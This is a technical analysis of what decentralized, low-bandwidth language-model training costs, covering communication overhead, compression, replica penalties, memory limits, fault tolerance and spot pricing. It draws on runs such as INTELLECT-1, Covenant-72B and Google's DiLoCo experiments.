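Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, but their replicas have to synchronize all of them. According to Douillard and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 uses about 35 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so it transfers about 19 times as much data per unit of computation as an ordinary model. In their simulation, computing still takes up close to 100 percent of the time at 4 Gbit/s with Streaming DiLoCo, whereas synchronizing at every step would need about 1,000 Gbit/s.

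### Three clusters with a 1 Gbit/s link

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, give an example with 100 billion parameters, three clusters and links of 1 Gbit/s. Each synchronization transfers

2 × 2/3 × 100 billion × 4 bytes ≈ 533 gigabytes,

which takes 4,267 seconds, or 1.18 hours. They assume 500 inner steps of one second each, or 0.14 hours of computing. Without overlap, the clusters would compute for only about 10 percent of the time. Overlap alone barely helps because the transfer takes more than eight times as long as the computing, so the clusters would still be idle for more than an hour in each round.

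| Compression | Transfer time | Computing share without overlap | With full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 s | 10% | 12% |
| 4 times (8-bit numbers) | 1,067 s | 32% | 47% |
| 8 times (4-bit numbers) | 533 s | 48% | 94% |
| 16 times | 267 s | 65% | 100% |
| 100 times | 43 s | 92% | 100% |

If communication overlaps with computation, about 8.5-fold compression eliminates the wait, which fits Qi and colleagues' conclusion that such a run needs more than tenfold compression. Without overlap, the run needs about 160-fold compression to spend 95 percent of its time computing. Overlap is therefore most valuable when developers do not want to compress heavily.

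Qi and colleagues also trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 Nvidia A800 GPUs, with links limited to 1 Gbit/s. Their full system processed 3,728 tokens per second, compared with 2,197 without overlap and 1,168 without their adaptive compression. Ordinary synchronization at every step processed only 10.4 tokens per second, the baseline for the 357-fold speedup in their abstract.

That speedup is a poor guide to cost, because nobody would choose the slow version it is measured against. If 3,728 tokens per second is the total for all 160 GPUs, they performed about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, or roughly 5 percent of their combined 16-bit peak. A well-run cluster reaches about 40 percent. The experiment shows that a model of this size can train over slow links, but at this speed each useful FLOP would cost about eight times as much as on the same chips in such a cluster.

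### Time lost in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

The best measurements come from the two large runs over the internet. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run that used up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, in as many as eight datacenters on three continents. Each server held a full copy of the model and divided it among its own GPUs, so only the pseudo-gradients crossed the internet. The servers took 100 inner steps between exchanges and sent 8-bit numbers, which reduced the data exchanged by a factor of 400 compared with ordinary data parallelism.

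The links between the servers had a maximum speed of 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s, and some suddenly slowed down for no apparent reason. Because the slowest link limits the whole ring, the software kept measuring all the connections and looked for the server order that made the slowest link as fast as possible. The virtual private network connecting the servers was also a bottleneck, especially between continents.

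Each participant in Covenant-72B's training had at least eight B200s, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. Each contributor took 30 inner steps, uploaded its compressed messages to Cloudflare's storage service and downloaded the messages that a checking system called Gauntlet had selected.

| Run | Computing per round | Synchronizing per round | Computing share | Added cost per FLOP |
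|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, United States only | 38 min | 103 s | 95.7% | 5% |
| INTELLECT-1, United States and Europe | 38 min | 382 s | 85.6% | 17% |
| INTELLECT-1, three continents | 38 min | 469 s | 83.0% | 20% |
| Covenant-72B | 20 min | 70 s | 94.5% | 6% |

The last column is the increase in cost if nothing else changes, or 1/*a* minus 1.

The INTELLECT-1 rows use median synchronization times, which make the run look slightly better than it was. A few synchronizations took up to twice as long as the median, and elsewhere Jaghouar and colleagues give a worldwide average of about 10 minutes, which would make the computing share 79 percent. Their statement that communication took only 2 to 10 percent of the time fits the American servers but not the worldwide run.

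They also report that utilization fell from 43.3 percent without communication to about 36 percent worldwide. This is the same loss measured another way, since 43.3 percent times 0.83 is 36 percent. The cost formula should therefore use 43.3 percent for *m* and 0.83 for *a*, to avoid counting the loss twice. While computing, the servers were as efficient as Meta's cluster for Llama 3.

#### How fast were Covenant-72B's connections?

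The 94.5 percent for Covenant-72B is the share of each round spent computing, given 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. However, *Covenant-72B* also reports that no participant downloaded faster than 500 "Mb/s" or uploaded faster than 110, which does not fit those 70 seconds. At 14 bits for one in 64 parameters, each message is about 2 gigabytes, so a participant had to download about 37 gigabytes per round from 19 others. At 500 megabits per second, this download takes ten minutes, and the upload at 110 takes more than two.

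If the unit is megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast, the download takes about 75 seconds and the upload 18, much closer to the measured time. Sarfi and colleagues report the same 70 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model with the same speed limits, but the two papers share a system and several authors, so this is not independent confirmation. Their test with an 8-billion-parameter model has a similar mismatch. Communication took 12 seconds, but downloading 14 messages at 500 megabits per second would take about 49 with the same compression.

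The participants therefore probably had connections of around 4 Gbit/s, which are common in datacenters but far faster than a typical home line. At 500 Mbit/s, they would have spent about 62 to 67 percent of the time computing, so the 94.5 percent figure is not evidence that such runs work well on ordinary office or home connections.

#### Idle time inside the computing window

A second problem is that the 20 minutes of computing were a fixed window, and the chips may have been idle for part of it. In each round, a participant processed 30 batches of 192 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or about 11.8 million tokens. For a model with 72 billion parameters, this takes 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over 20 minutes on eight GPUs, that averages 5.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU, about 24 percent of a B200's 16-bit peak.

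Either the software used the GPUs much less efficiently than Meta's did, or fast participants finished early and waited for the window to close. If they waited, part of the 20 minutes was idle time, and the true computing share was below 94.5 percent. Either way, more was lost within the window than to communication. Raising utilization from 24 to 40 percent would cut the cost per FLOP by about 40 percent, while eliminating the 70 seconds would cut it by less than 6 percent.

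### Where slow links still cost a lot

Home connections are still too slow for large models. With Covenant-72B's compression and 30 inner steps, uploading the messages for Epoch AI's 671-billion-parameter model at 60 megabits per second would take about seven months, down from 5,000 years. This estimate excludes downloads and assumes that each household has enough memory for a full replica.

Machines without that much memory have to split the model among them and exchange intermediate results within every step, instead of communicating once every 30 or 100 steps. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) tested a setup in which well-equipped participants each hold a full replica, while weaker ones form groups that split one among them and compress the intermediate results they exchange. This worked with a modest loss of model quality, but the largest model tested had only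 1 billion parameters.

Overlap also has limits on slow links. In INTELLECT-1, five inner steps took just under two minutes, while a worldwide synchronization took almost eight. A five-step overlap would have hidden only about a quarter of the wait if the servers had sent the whole model at once. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that overlap brought almost no gain on the slow connections it was designed for. Overlap was also unstable without fragments. Two test runs of 1.5-billion-parameter models failed after about 900 and 500 steps, even though the second used the settings recommended for Streaming DiLoCo. Developers who want to benefit from overlap probably have to use fragments too.

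Exchanging only some of the parameters between replicas works well on links of 1 Gbit/s or more. *SPICE* (2026), which uses this method, trained almost as fast at 1 Gbit/s as at 10 Gbit/s, while methods that send all parameters slowed down. The experiment limited bandwidth but did not add the delays and broken connections of the internet.

### Traffic and storage bills

Communication can also cost money directly, because some providers charge for data that leaves their network. The following estimates use an illustrative price of 5 cents per gigabyte.

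In INTELLECT-1's worldwide setup, each server sent almost 19 gigabytes per synchronization, or about 3 gigabytes per GPU-hour. Traffic fees would add 15 cents to each GPU-hour, about 5 percent of the late-2026 market price of an H100. For Covenant-72B, downloads come to about 13 gigabytes per GPU-hour, which would add 66 cents, or 7 percent of the late-November 2026 price of a B200. That is about as much as the 70 seconds of waiting cost. Using a provider that does not charge for downloads would eliminate these fees, so the choice of provider matters as much here as further work on the software.

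Shared storage is much cheaper. Keeping every message used to train Covenant-72B would take roughly 180 terabytes by the end of the run. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, also an illustrative price, this would cost about $3,600 a month, while renting 160 B200s would cost around $1.1 million a month. Participants can also delete old messages once everyone has used them. The training text takes even less space, about 50 megabytes per participant per round at 4 bytes per token.

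Compression saves money as well as time. When Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens, the two replicas exchanged 441 terabytes with ordinary data parallelism and 1.1 terabytes with Streaming DiLoCo. At 5 cents per gigabyte, the traffic would cost about $22,000 with ordinary data parallelism and $55 with Streaming DiLoCo. The computation would cost about $400 on rented H100s.

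### Communication's part of the cost gap

On rented H100s, 10¹⁸ useful FLOP cost $2.14 before any loss from slow links, compared with $0.62 for the owner of a GB200 cluster. The renter's cost would rise to $2.26 if the hardware spent 94.5 percent of its time computing, as in Covenant-72B, and to $2.58 at the 83 percent INTELLECT-1 reached when training worldwide. Waiting therefore accounts for about 7 percent of the gap between renter and owner in the first case and 22 percent in the second. Traffic fees could add several more percentage points, but most of the gap comes from the price of the hardware.

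For datacenter machines with connections of roughly a gigabit per second or more, eliminating all waiting on communication would save at most about a sixth of the cost of a worldwide run like INTELLECT-1, and at most about a twentieth for one like Covenant-72B.

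## Extra computation needed to reach the same model quality

Infrequent synchronization keeps chips busy, but it also changes what the model learns. In ordinary data parallelism, all replicas compute their gradients from the same parameters, so averaging eight gradients has the same effect as processing one large batch. Under DiLoCo, this is true only for the first inner step after each synchronization. Each replica then moves to slightly different parameters, based on its own small share of the text, and computes its next gradient there. After 30 steps, some of the changes are similar across replicas and others differ. Averaging keeps the similar changes and cancels much of the rest, which also took computation to produce.

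*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified version of DiLoCo, that training with several replicas produces more noise than training with one at the same total batch size and learning rates. Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MuLoCo*, observed the effect in a model with 416 million parameters. They continued training from the same saved copies of the model for 30 steps with 1 to 16 replicas, and found that the more replicas they used, the further the direction of the averaged parameter change was from that of the single-replica change.

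### Converting loss into FLOP

Researchers usually measure this damage as a difference in loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. The cost formula uses a difference in compute, so the difference in loss must be converted with a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, provide one for ordinary data-parallel training. With *N* parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient ratio,

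loss ≈ 18.129 × *N*^(−0.0953).

Training such a model takes 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP. Compute therefore grows with the square of *N*, and since 2 / 0.0953 is about 21,

**FLOP multiple ≈ (distributed loss / cluster loss)²¹.**

A loss 1 percent higher means the run used 1.23 times the compute a cluster would have needed for the same quality. The statistical efficiency *s* is the inverse, about 0.81.

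This conversion probably gives multiples that are too low for large models. It assumes that loss can fall to zero, but no model can predict every next word, so some loss always remains. Near that minimum, closing the same gap in loss takes much more compute.

### Google's experiments with up to eight replicas

Charles and colleagues at Google trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used both ordinary training and DiLoCo with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas that synchronized every 30 steps. For each combination, they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters using settings predicted from the smaller ones. The replicas split the training text between them, so adding replicas did not increase the total amount of text.

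| Parameters | Ordinary training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | FLOP multiple, 8 replicas against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 2.27 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 | 1.71 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.52 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 1.43 |
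| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.36 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – | – |

The losses come from the paper, and the last column applies the conversion above.

DiLoCo with one replica beat ordinary training at every model size, even though it saves no communication, because the outer step with its momentum improves learning by itself. Charles and colleagues also stress that DiLoCo with two replicas beat ordinary training from 2.4 billion parameters upward. But a single cluster can use the outer step too, and then it does at least as well as two replicas. One-replica DiLoCo is therefore a fairer baseline for a well-run cluster than ordinary training.

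The penalty clearly shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. With four replicas, the FLOP multiple falls from 1.54 for the smallest model to 1.14 at 2.4 billion parameters and 1.11 at both 4 and 10 billion. Prime Intellect got a similar result in 2024, when training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four servers took about 20 percent more compute than training it in one cluster.

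The penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. With four replicas, the loss was higher than in ordinary training by 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. (The paper lists 0.18 percent for the 4-billion model, which does not match the losses it reports.) The two largest models were trained without individual tuning, which might explain why the penalty stopped shrinking.

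### More than eight replicas

Epoch AI derived its factor of 1.5 for eight replicas from these results and extended the trend to larger numbers. If the penalty is a power of the number of replicas *M*, the exponent is ln 1.5 / ln 8, or about 0.195:

FLOP multiple ≈ *M*^0.195

This gives compute multiples of 1.8 for 20 replicas and 6 for 10,000. The factor of 1.5 fits the model with 550 million parameters. Using the 2.4-billion-parameter model instead lowers the exponent to 0.147 and the multiples to about 1.6 and 3.9. If model size were the only correction, Epoch AI's estimate would be too pessimistic for large models.

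However, the penalty grows faster than this curve when there are many replicas. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained models with up to 128 replicas, again synchronizing every 30 steps. They also tested a new method, IsoLoCo. Converting their losses with the same rule, and using ordinary training as the baseline, gives these FLOP multiples:

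| Replicas | Exponent 0.195 | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 178 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 24 | – | 7.0 | – |

The largest multiples are rough estimates. A scaling law fitted to the two cluster runs by Horoi and colleagues would raise the multiple of 24 to about 36. At either multiple, most of the compute used with 128 replicas is wasted.

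Part of the reason is that the total batch size stayed the same. For the smaller model it was 524,000 tokens, so each of 128 replicas processed only about 4,100 tokens per step, or two passages of text. A participant in Covenant-72B's training processed almost 100 times as many. Larger batches would help, but only up to a point, because the best total batch size grows more slowly than the number of replicas. Charles and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the cube root of that number, so doubling the replicas raises it by about 27 percent and leaves each replica with 37 percent less text per step.

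Ten thousand replicas would make this problem extreme. If each processed as many tokens per step as a participant in Covenant-72B's training, a run on 15 trillion tokens would last about 3,800 steps and synchronize fewer than 130 times, whereas DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps on a similar amount of text. A project with 10,000 machines would do better to group them into a few dozen large replicas, but that requires fast connections within each group, which pooled clusters have but scattered home computers don't.

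### Synchronizing less often

Taking more inner steps between synchronizations also increases the compute needed to reach a given loss. With eight replicas and 178 million parameters, Horoi and colleagues measured a loss of 2.950 when DiLoCo synchronized every 30 steps, 2.976 at 120 steps and 3.008 at 240. Matching the 30-step loss would therefore take about 20 percent more compute at 120 steps and about 50 percent more at 240. Charles and colleagues found that long intervals degrade larger models less.

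Synchronizing less often can still be worthwhile on slow links. INTELLECT-1's worldwide setup spent 83 percent of its time computing when it synchronized every 100 steps, and would have spent only 59 percent if it had synchronized every 30. The longer interval therefore yielded 40 percent more training per paid hour, while probably reducing learning by less than 20 percent.

### Methods that reduce the penalty

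Two recent methods address the problem of updates canceling out. The change to a matrix of parameters can be broken down into independent directions, a few of which usually dominate, and both methods make these directions about equally strong. MuLoCo does this in the inner steps by replacing AdamW with the Muon optimizer. IsoLoCo keeps AdamW and does it only once per round, after averaging. Horoi and colleagues found that almost all of IsoLoCo's benefit comes from weakening the dominant directions.

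IsoLoCo makes a large difference in the table above, but some of its gain is unrelated to distribution. With 512 million parameters and a single replica, it reached a loss of 2.589, against 2.633 for ordinary training. Relative to single-replica IsoLoCo, the FLOP multiple is about 1.2 for 8 replicas and 2.7 for 64. IsoLoCo still outperformed DiLoCo at 1 billion parameters, the largest model tested. Nobody has yet shown that this advantage holds under the heavy compression that slow links require.

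Thérien and colleagues tested MuLoCo more extensively, tuning it on models of up to 3.1 billion parameters with up to 16 replicas. It always reached a lower loss than DiLoCo and added less than 1 percent to the training time. Compression to 4 bits caused no measurable harm.

They then trained models with 15 billion parameters, using settings extrapolated from the smaller ones:

| Training method | Replicas | Loss | Average benchmark accuracy |
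|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, AdamW | – | 1.887 | 66.2% |
| Ordinary, Muon | – | 1.864 | 66.8% |
| DiLoCo | 16 | 1.906 | 65.7% |
| MuLoCo | 16 | 1.917 | 65.9% |

At this size, MuLoCo with 16 replicas had a higher loss than DiLoCo. The paper's abstract does not mention this and describes MuLoCo with 16 replicas as one that "nearly matches single-worker performance", which fits the benchmark scores better than the loss. The extrapolated settings may have been poor, and MuLoCo used a larger batch, but its advantage over DiLoCo remains unproven beyond 3.1 billion parameters.

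The DiLoCo result is the best available guide to the penalty in a large run with many replicas. Its loss was 1 percent higher than with AdamW, which means DiLoCo would need about 1.23 times as many FLOPs to reach the same loss. This multiple rises to about 1.7 if the loss has a floor of 1.711, as Thérien and colleagues estimated. They suspect that their estimate of the floor is too high, so the true multiple is probably between 1.23 and 1.7. Compared with a cluster that used Muon, the multiple would be higher, at least 1.6.

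### Models that are too small for their data

Each replica of the model has to fit in the memory of its owner's hardware. If the best model for a given amount of compute is too large, the project can train a smaller one on more text, but the smaller model needs more compute to reach the same quality.

A simplified form of the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a DeepMind language model, shows how much. In this law the loss consists of a floor plus two terms, one that falls as the model grows and one that falls as it sees more text. Published fits give both terms an exponent of roughly one third. If they are equal, both terms contribute the same amount to the loss of an efficiently trained model. A model *k* times smaller can then reach the same loss only with *d* times as much text, where

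*k*^(1/3) + *d*^(−1/3) = 2.

The FLOP multiple is *d*/*k*.

| Size relative to the efficient model | Text needed | FLOP multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 times | 1.2 |
| A third | 5.8 times | 1.9 |
| A quarter | 14 times | 3.6 |
| An eighth or less | No amount is enough | – |

A model half the most efficient size needs little extra computation to reach the same quality, but the extra computation rises steeply as the model shrinks further. At 10 bytes per parameter, a machine with 24 gigabytes of memory can train a model with at most 2.4 billion parameters. The most efficient size for the compute spent on Covenant-72B is about 63 billion parameters, 26 times as large, and the smaller model could not match that model's quality however much text it was trained on.

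Servers with eight datacenter GPUs largely avoid this problem. Covenant-72B was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter, close to the efficient ratio. INTELLECT-1 was trained on 100, which by this formula took about 24 percent more compute than necessary. Such overtraining is often deliberate, because a smaller model is cheaper to use afterwards. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. Overtraining counts as a cost of distribution only when a lack of memory forces it.

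Overtraining does not seem to make the replica penalty worse. Charles and colleagues trained on 4 and 16 times the efficient amount of text with up to four replicas, and DiLoCo's performance relative to ordinary training stayed roughly the same. A project with many small machines would therefore incur the overtraining and replica penalties multiplied together.

### Splitting the model between sites

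Machines with little memory can each hold a few of the model's layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. SWARM, a method from 2023, makes this work over the internet. Splitting the model this way doesn't change the arithmetic of training, so *s* stays at 1, but it lowers the computing share *a* because the machines must exchange data for every token.

Epoch AI describes a "square-cube law" that favors large models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data the machines have to send but quadruples the arithmetic they do, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

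This is not enough for medium-sized models on home connections. Each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model outputs 4,096 numbers per token. A machine in the middle of the chain sends that many numbers forward for each token and the same number back during the backward pass. At 16 bits per number and 60 megabits per second, it can handle about 460 tokens per second. If it holds an eighth of the model, this is less than 0.3 percent of an H100's peak speed.

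Pluralis Research's Protocol Models therefore force each layer's output into a small subspace, a restricted set of patterns that takes far fewer numbers to describe. This reduces the data sent by a factor of up to 100. In the example above, the H100 could then run at about 28 percent of its peak, compared with the 40 percent typical of a good cluster. Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, in addition to its volunteer run.

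The restriction also changes the model, so it can lower *s*. The two finished models show that the method works, but not how much compute a cluster would have needed to match their quality.

### Experts that never synchronize

Another approach avoids both synchronization and large replicas. *Decentralized Diffusion Models* (McAllister, Tancik and colleagues, CVPR 2025) divided a collection of images into groups and trained a separate image generator, called an expert, on each. The experts exchanged nothing during training. When a user requests an image, a small additional model called a router chooses which experts to use. The combined system matched or beat a single model trained on all the images with the same number of training FLOP, so by that measure *s* is at least 1.

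Language models may not benefit as much. Images fall into fairly separate visual groups, so an expert on landscapes loses little by never seeing portraits. But a question about the tax treatment of a software company draws on law, accounting and computing. Every language expert would also have to learn grammar, basic facts and reasoning again from its own share of the text. The comparison also favors the experts because together they have many more parameters than the single model. A cluster could get a similar advantage by training a mixture-of-experts model, whose experts could share what they learn.

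### Benchmark scores of finished models

Supporters of decentralized training often cite benchmark scores as evidence that it loses little quality. *Covenant-72B* compares several models on the same seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. The compute figures below equal 6 × parameters × tokens, and the last column averages the published scores.

| Model | Trained | Compute (FLOP) | Average score |
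|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6.0 × 10²² | 57.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | In a cluster | 8.4 × 10²² | 61.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 49.0% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 69.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | In a cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In a cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 71.3% |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than K2 with 13 percent less compute, and came within two points of LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute. However, differences in training data could hide any extra computation that distribution required. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and Covenant-72B had newer training data, including a final stage with selected code, mathematics and instructions that improved its results on the harder tests. The report on Covenant-72B describes the comparisons as "not fully controlled". After both models were trained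 further as chatbots, K2 led by 15 points on school mathematics problems and Covenant-72B led by 19 on following instructions.

Factors other than drift between replicas can matter a lot for model quality. Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and scored far lower, even though its training method avoids drift by synchronizing after every step.

Benchmarks are also too coarse to detect a penalty of the expected size. In the 15-billion-parameter experiment, DiLoCo with 16 replicas wasted roughly 20 to 40 percent of its compute, but its average score was only half a point lower than with ordinary AdamW training. The effect of a similar waste on Covenant-72B's scores would be indistinguishable from the effects of differences in data.

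Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, gives INTELLECT-1 an estimated score of about 98. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained centrally with similar compute at around the same time, scores about the same. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the loss of quality from distributed training is modest.

However, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B is very easy to match with that much compute. It has only 1.5 billion parameters, so it must have been trained on well over 4,000 tokens per parameter to use as much compute as INTELLECT-1. By the simplified scaling law, such a small model needs about nine times as much compute as an efficient one of the same quality. It also specializes in programming, so a general index is a poor basis for comparison. LLaMA-2-7B is closer to INTELLECT-1 in size and purpose. It scored higher on all seven tests with 1.4 times INTELLECT-1's compute, even though it was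 more than a year older.

### What the penalty adds to the cost

If rented H100s spend the same share of their time computing as in Covenant-72B, 10¹⁸ useful FLOP cost $2.26, before counting any extra computation needed to reach the same model quality. Only 12 cents of that is for time spent waiting for the network. Applying the FLOP multiples of 1.23 and 1.7 from the 15-billion-parameter experiment raises the cost to between $2.80 and $3.80.

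Covenant-72B may have lost less, because it is larger and its training method, SparseLoCo, did better than DiLoCo in small experiments. But nobody can tell how much less without a cluster run on the same data. A project trying to cut its costs would therefore probably gain more from improving what its replicas learn between synchronizations than from reducing their idle time.

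## Machines that drop out and participants who cannot be trusted

Some of the computation a project pays for doesn't contribute to the trained model. A machine can fail before saving its work, and a project that accepts work from strangers has to check it and discard some of it. Both problems raise the redundancy factor *r*. Interruptions also lower the computing share *a*, because machines sit idle during repairs.

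### What an interruption costs

In ordinary synchronous training, every accelerator takes part in every step, so one fault stops them all. The run then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimizer's state. If the software saves a checkpoint every *I* minutes, a failure destroys *I*/2 minutes of work on average. With a recovery time of *R* minutes and a failure every *T* minutes,

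**useful share of time ≈ 1 − (*R* + *I*/2) / *T***

Recovery time lowers *a*, and repeated work raises *r*. If machines fail independently, *T* is one machine's average time between failures divided by the number of machines.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers from Meta. On about 100,000 GPUs, a failure is expected every 18 minutes, and restarting takes up to 10 minutes. If the software saves a checkpoint every 2 minutes, the run must also repeat an average of 1 minute of work after each failure. With a 10-minute restart, it loses 11 of every 18 minutes, so the useful share is 39 percent. In the cost formula, *a* is 8/18, or 0.44, and *r* is 8/7, or 1.14. The paper gives the useful share as 44 percent because it leaves out the repeated work.

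Saving more often reduces the work repeated after a failure, but each save may pause training. The best interval between saves is roughly the square root of 2 × the length of the pause × the training time between failures. With 8 minutes of training between failures and the 23.6-second pause that Foreman measured, the best interval would be about two and a half minutes.

Recovery also takes longer in larger clusters. At Meta, setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacements could take another five minutes unless engineers kept spare GPUs ready, and idle spares cost money. Because failures become more frequent and recovery takes longer, the lost time grows faster than the cluster. Still, synchronous training on about 32,000 GPUs lost only 3 to 5 percent of its time.

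The 18-minute figure may be too pessimistic. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate on 98,000 GPUs would mean a failure every 51 minutes. With ten-minute restarts, the useful share would be about 80 percent before subtracting repeated work, almost twice Meta's figure.

### Training that continues after a failure

Dividing a run into loosely connected parts can save money because a fault then stops only one part. Meta's new system splits 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas across four buildings. The replicas still synchronize after every step, but when one fails, the others continue without it. The failed replica later copies the current model from a healthy one and rejoins.

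Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises the useful share from 44 to 80 percent. Out of every 18 minutes, all replicas train for 8 minutes, 11 of them train for another 7, and the whole run stops for 3.

Assuming a three-minute stop is optimistic. In the only full-scale test, the run stopped for about three minutes when the engineers shut down a replica, and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The engineers traced 90 seconds of this to a system that smooths power consumption and to a software bug. They found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured stops, the useful share would be about 71 percent, still far higher than with synchronous recovery.

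Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, also lets replicas train without waiting for one another. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own replica. A central program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and merges one fragment of the model at a time. It waits only for a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, which can be as low as one. If there is time to spare, it also gives slower learners a short "grace window" to report.

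When the syncer merges a fragment, it gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, then sends the result to every learner. A learner that returns after a short outage receives the current fragments one by one. After a long outage, it copies its state from another learner.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares the useful share of chip time under different arrangements:

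| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, every chip required | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, can continue with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

At 1.2 million chips, switching from the better synchronous method to eight learners would cut the cost of each useful hour by about a third.

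These percentages come from a simulation, because Google used only thousands of real chips. Each simulated chip fails once a year on average, a rate the researchers chose arbitrarily. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, about 860,000 GPUs would produce as many failures as Google's 150,000 simulated chips. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that a synchronous run can reorganize itself within tens of seconds, whereas Meta needed up to ten minutes.

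The saving also has to exceed any loss in what the model learns. At 150,000 simulated chips, eight learners provide about 11 percent more useful time than the better synchronous method. But Charles and colleagues found that at 2.4 billion parameters, eight DiLoCo replicas needed 36 percent more compute than one. An increase of that size would outweigh the gain at 150,000 chips, but not the 52 percent gain at 1.2 million.

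Google's own tests showed no clear drop in benchmark scores from training with eight learners instead of synchronously. With simulated failures at 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks with eight learners and 69.7 percent with synchronous training. On image benchmarks, it scored 58.6 and 59.4 percent, respectively.

An owner can also use this method within a single campus. The saving comes from letting parts of the run work independently, which they can do even when they are close together.

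### Slow machines

A slow machine can delay a synchronous run almost as much as one that fails. Google tested this with eight learners on two types of TPU. The slowest learners were 18 percent behind the fastest, and Google added a further 10 percent variation in speed.

| Syncer's rule | Useful share of time | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
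| Wait for one | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Wait for one, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Waiting for only one learner kept all the chips busy but produced a much worse model, because most merges included only one learner's work. The grace window solved this without making the chips wait. A project that reports only how busy its machines are could miss a serious loss of statistical efficiency.

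### When a spot discount is used up

Spot machines are cheap because the provider may take them back at short notice. Whether the discount makes up for the interruptions follows from the formula above. With a discount *d*, a spot machine costs as much per useful hour as a reliable one when the run loses exactly the share *d* of its time:

**break-even time between interruptions = (*R* + *I*/2) / *d***

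Suppose each interruption causes 15 minutes of recovery and repeated work. With a 50 percent discount, the run breaks even at one interruption every 30 minutes. If 20 servers train together and all have to stop whenever one disappears, each server has to last 10 hours on average. If only the affected server loses time, 30 minutes is enough.

| Discount | Break-even time per server if all 20 stop | If only one stops |
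|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 hours | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 10 hours | 30 minutes |
| 70% | 7.1 hours | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 5.6 hours | 17 minutes |

The times in the middle column would be ten times as long for 200 servers that all stop together. Spot machines are therefore poorly suited to large synchronous runs and much better suited to methods like Decoupled DiLoCo.

Large discounts made spot training attractive in the past. *The ISTI Rapid Response on Exploring Cloud Computing 2018* (2019) reported discounts of up to 90 percent and recommended saving checkpoints automatically. *Varuna* (2021), which describes a system for training models with billions of parameters on ordinary cloud machines, reported cutting the cost "by a significant factor".

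*Bamboo* (2022) recovers faster from interruptions but has a higher *r*. Its machines perform some computation redundantly, so training can resume quickly after the provider takes one back. In tests with six models, this gave better value than regular machines or spot machines that restarted from checkpoints. But the extra computation is wasted when no interruption occurs, so it makes sense only if interruptions are frequent.

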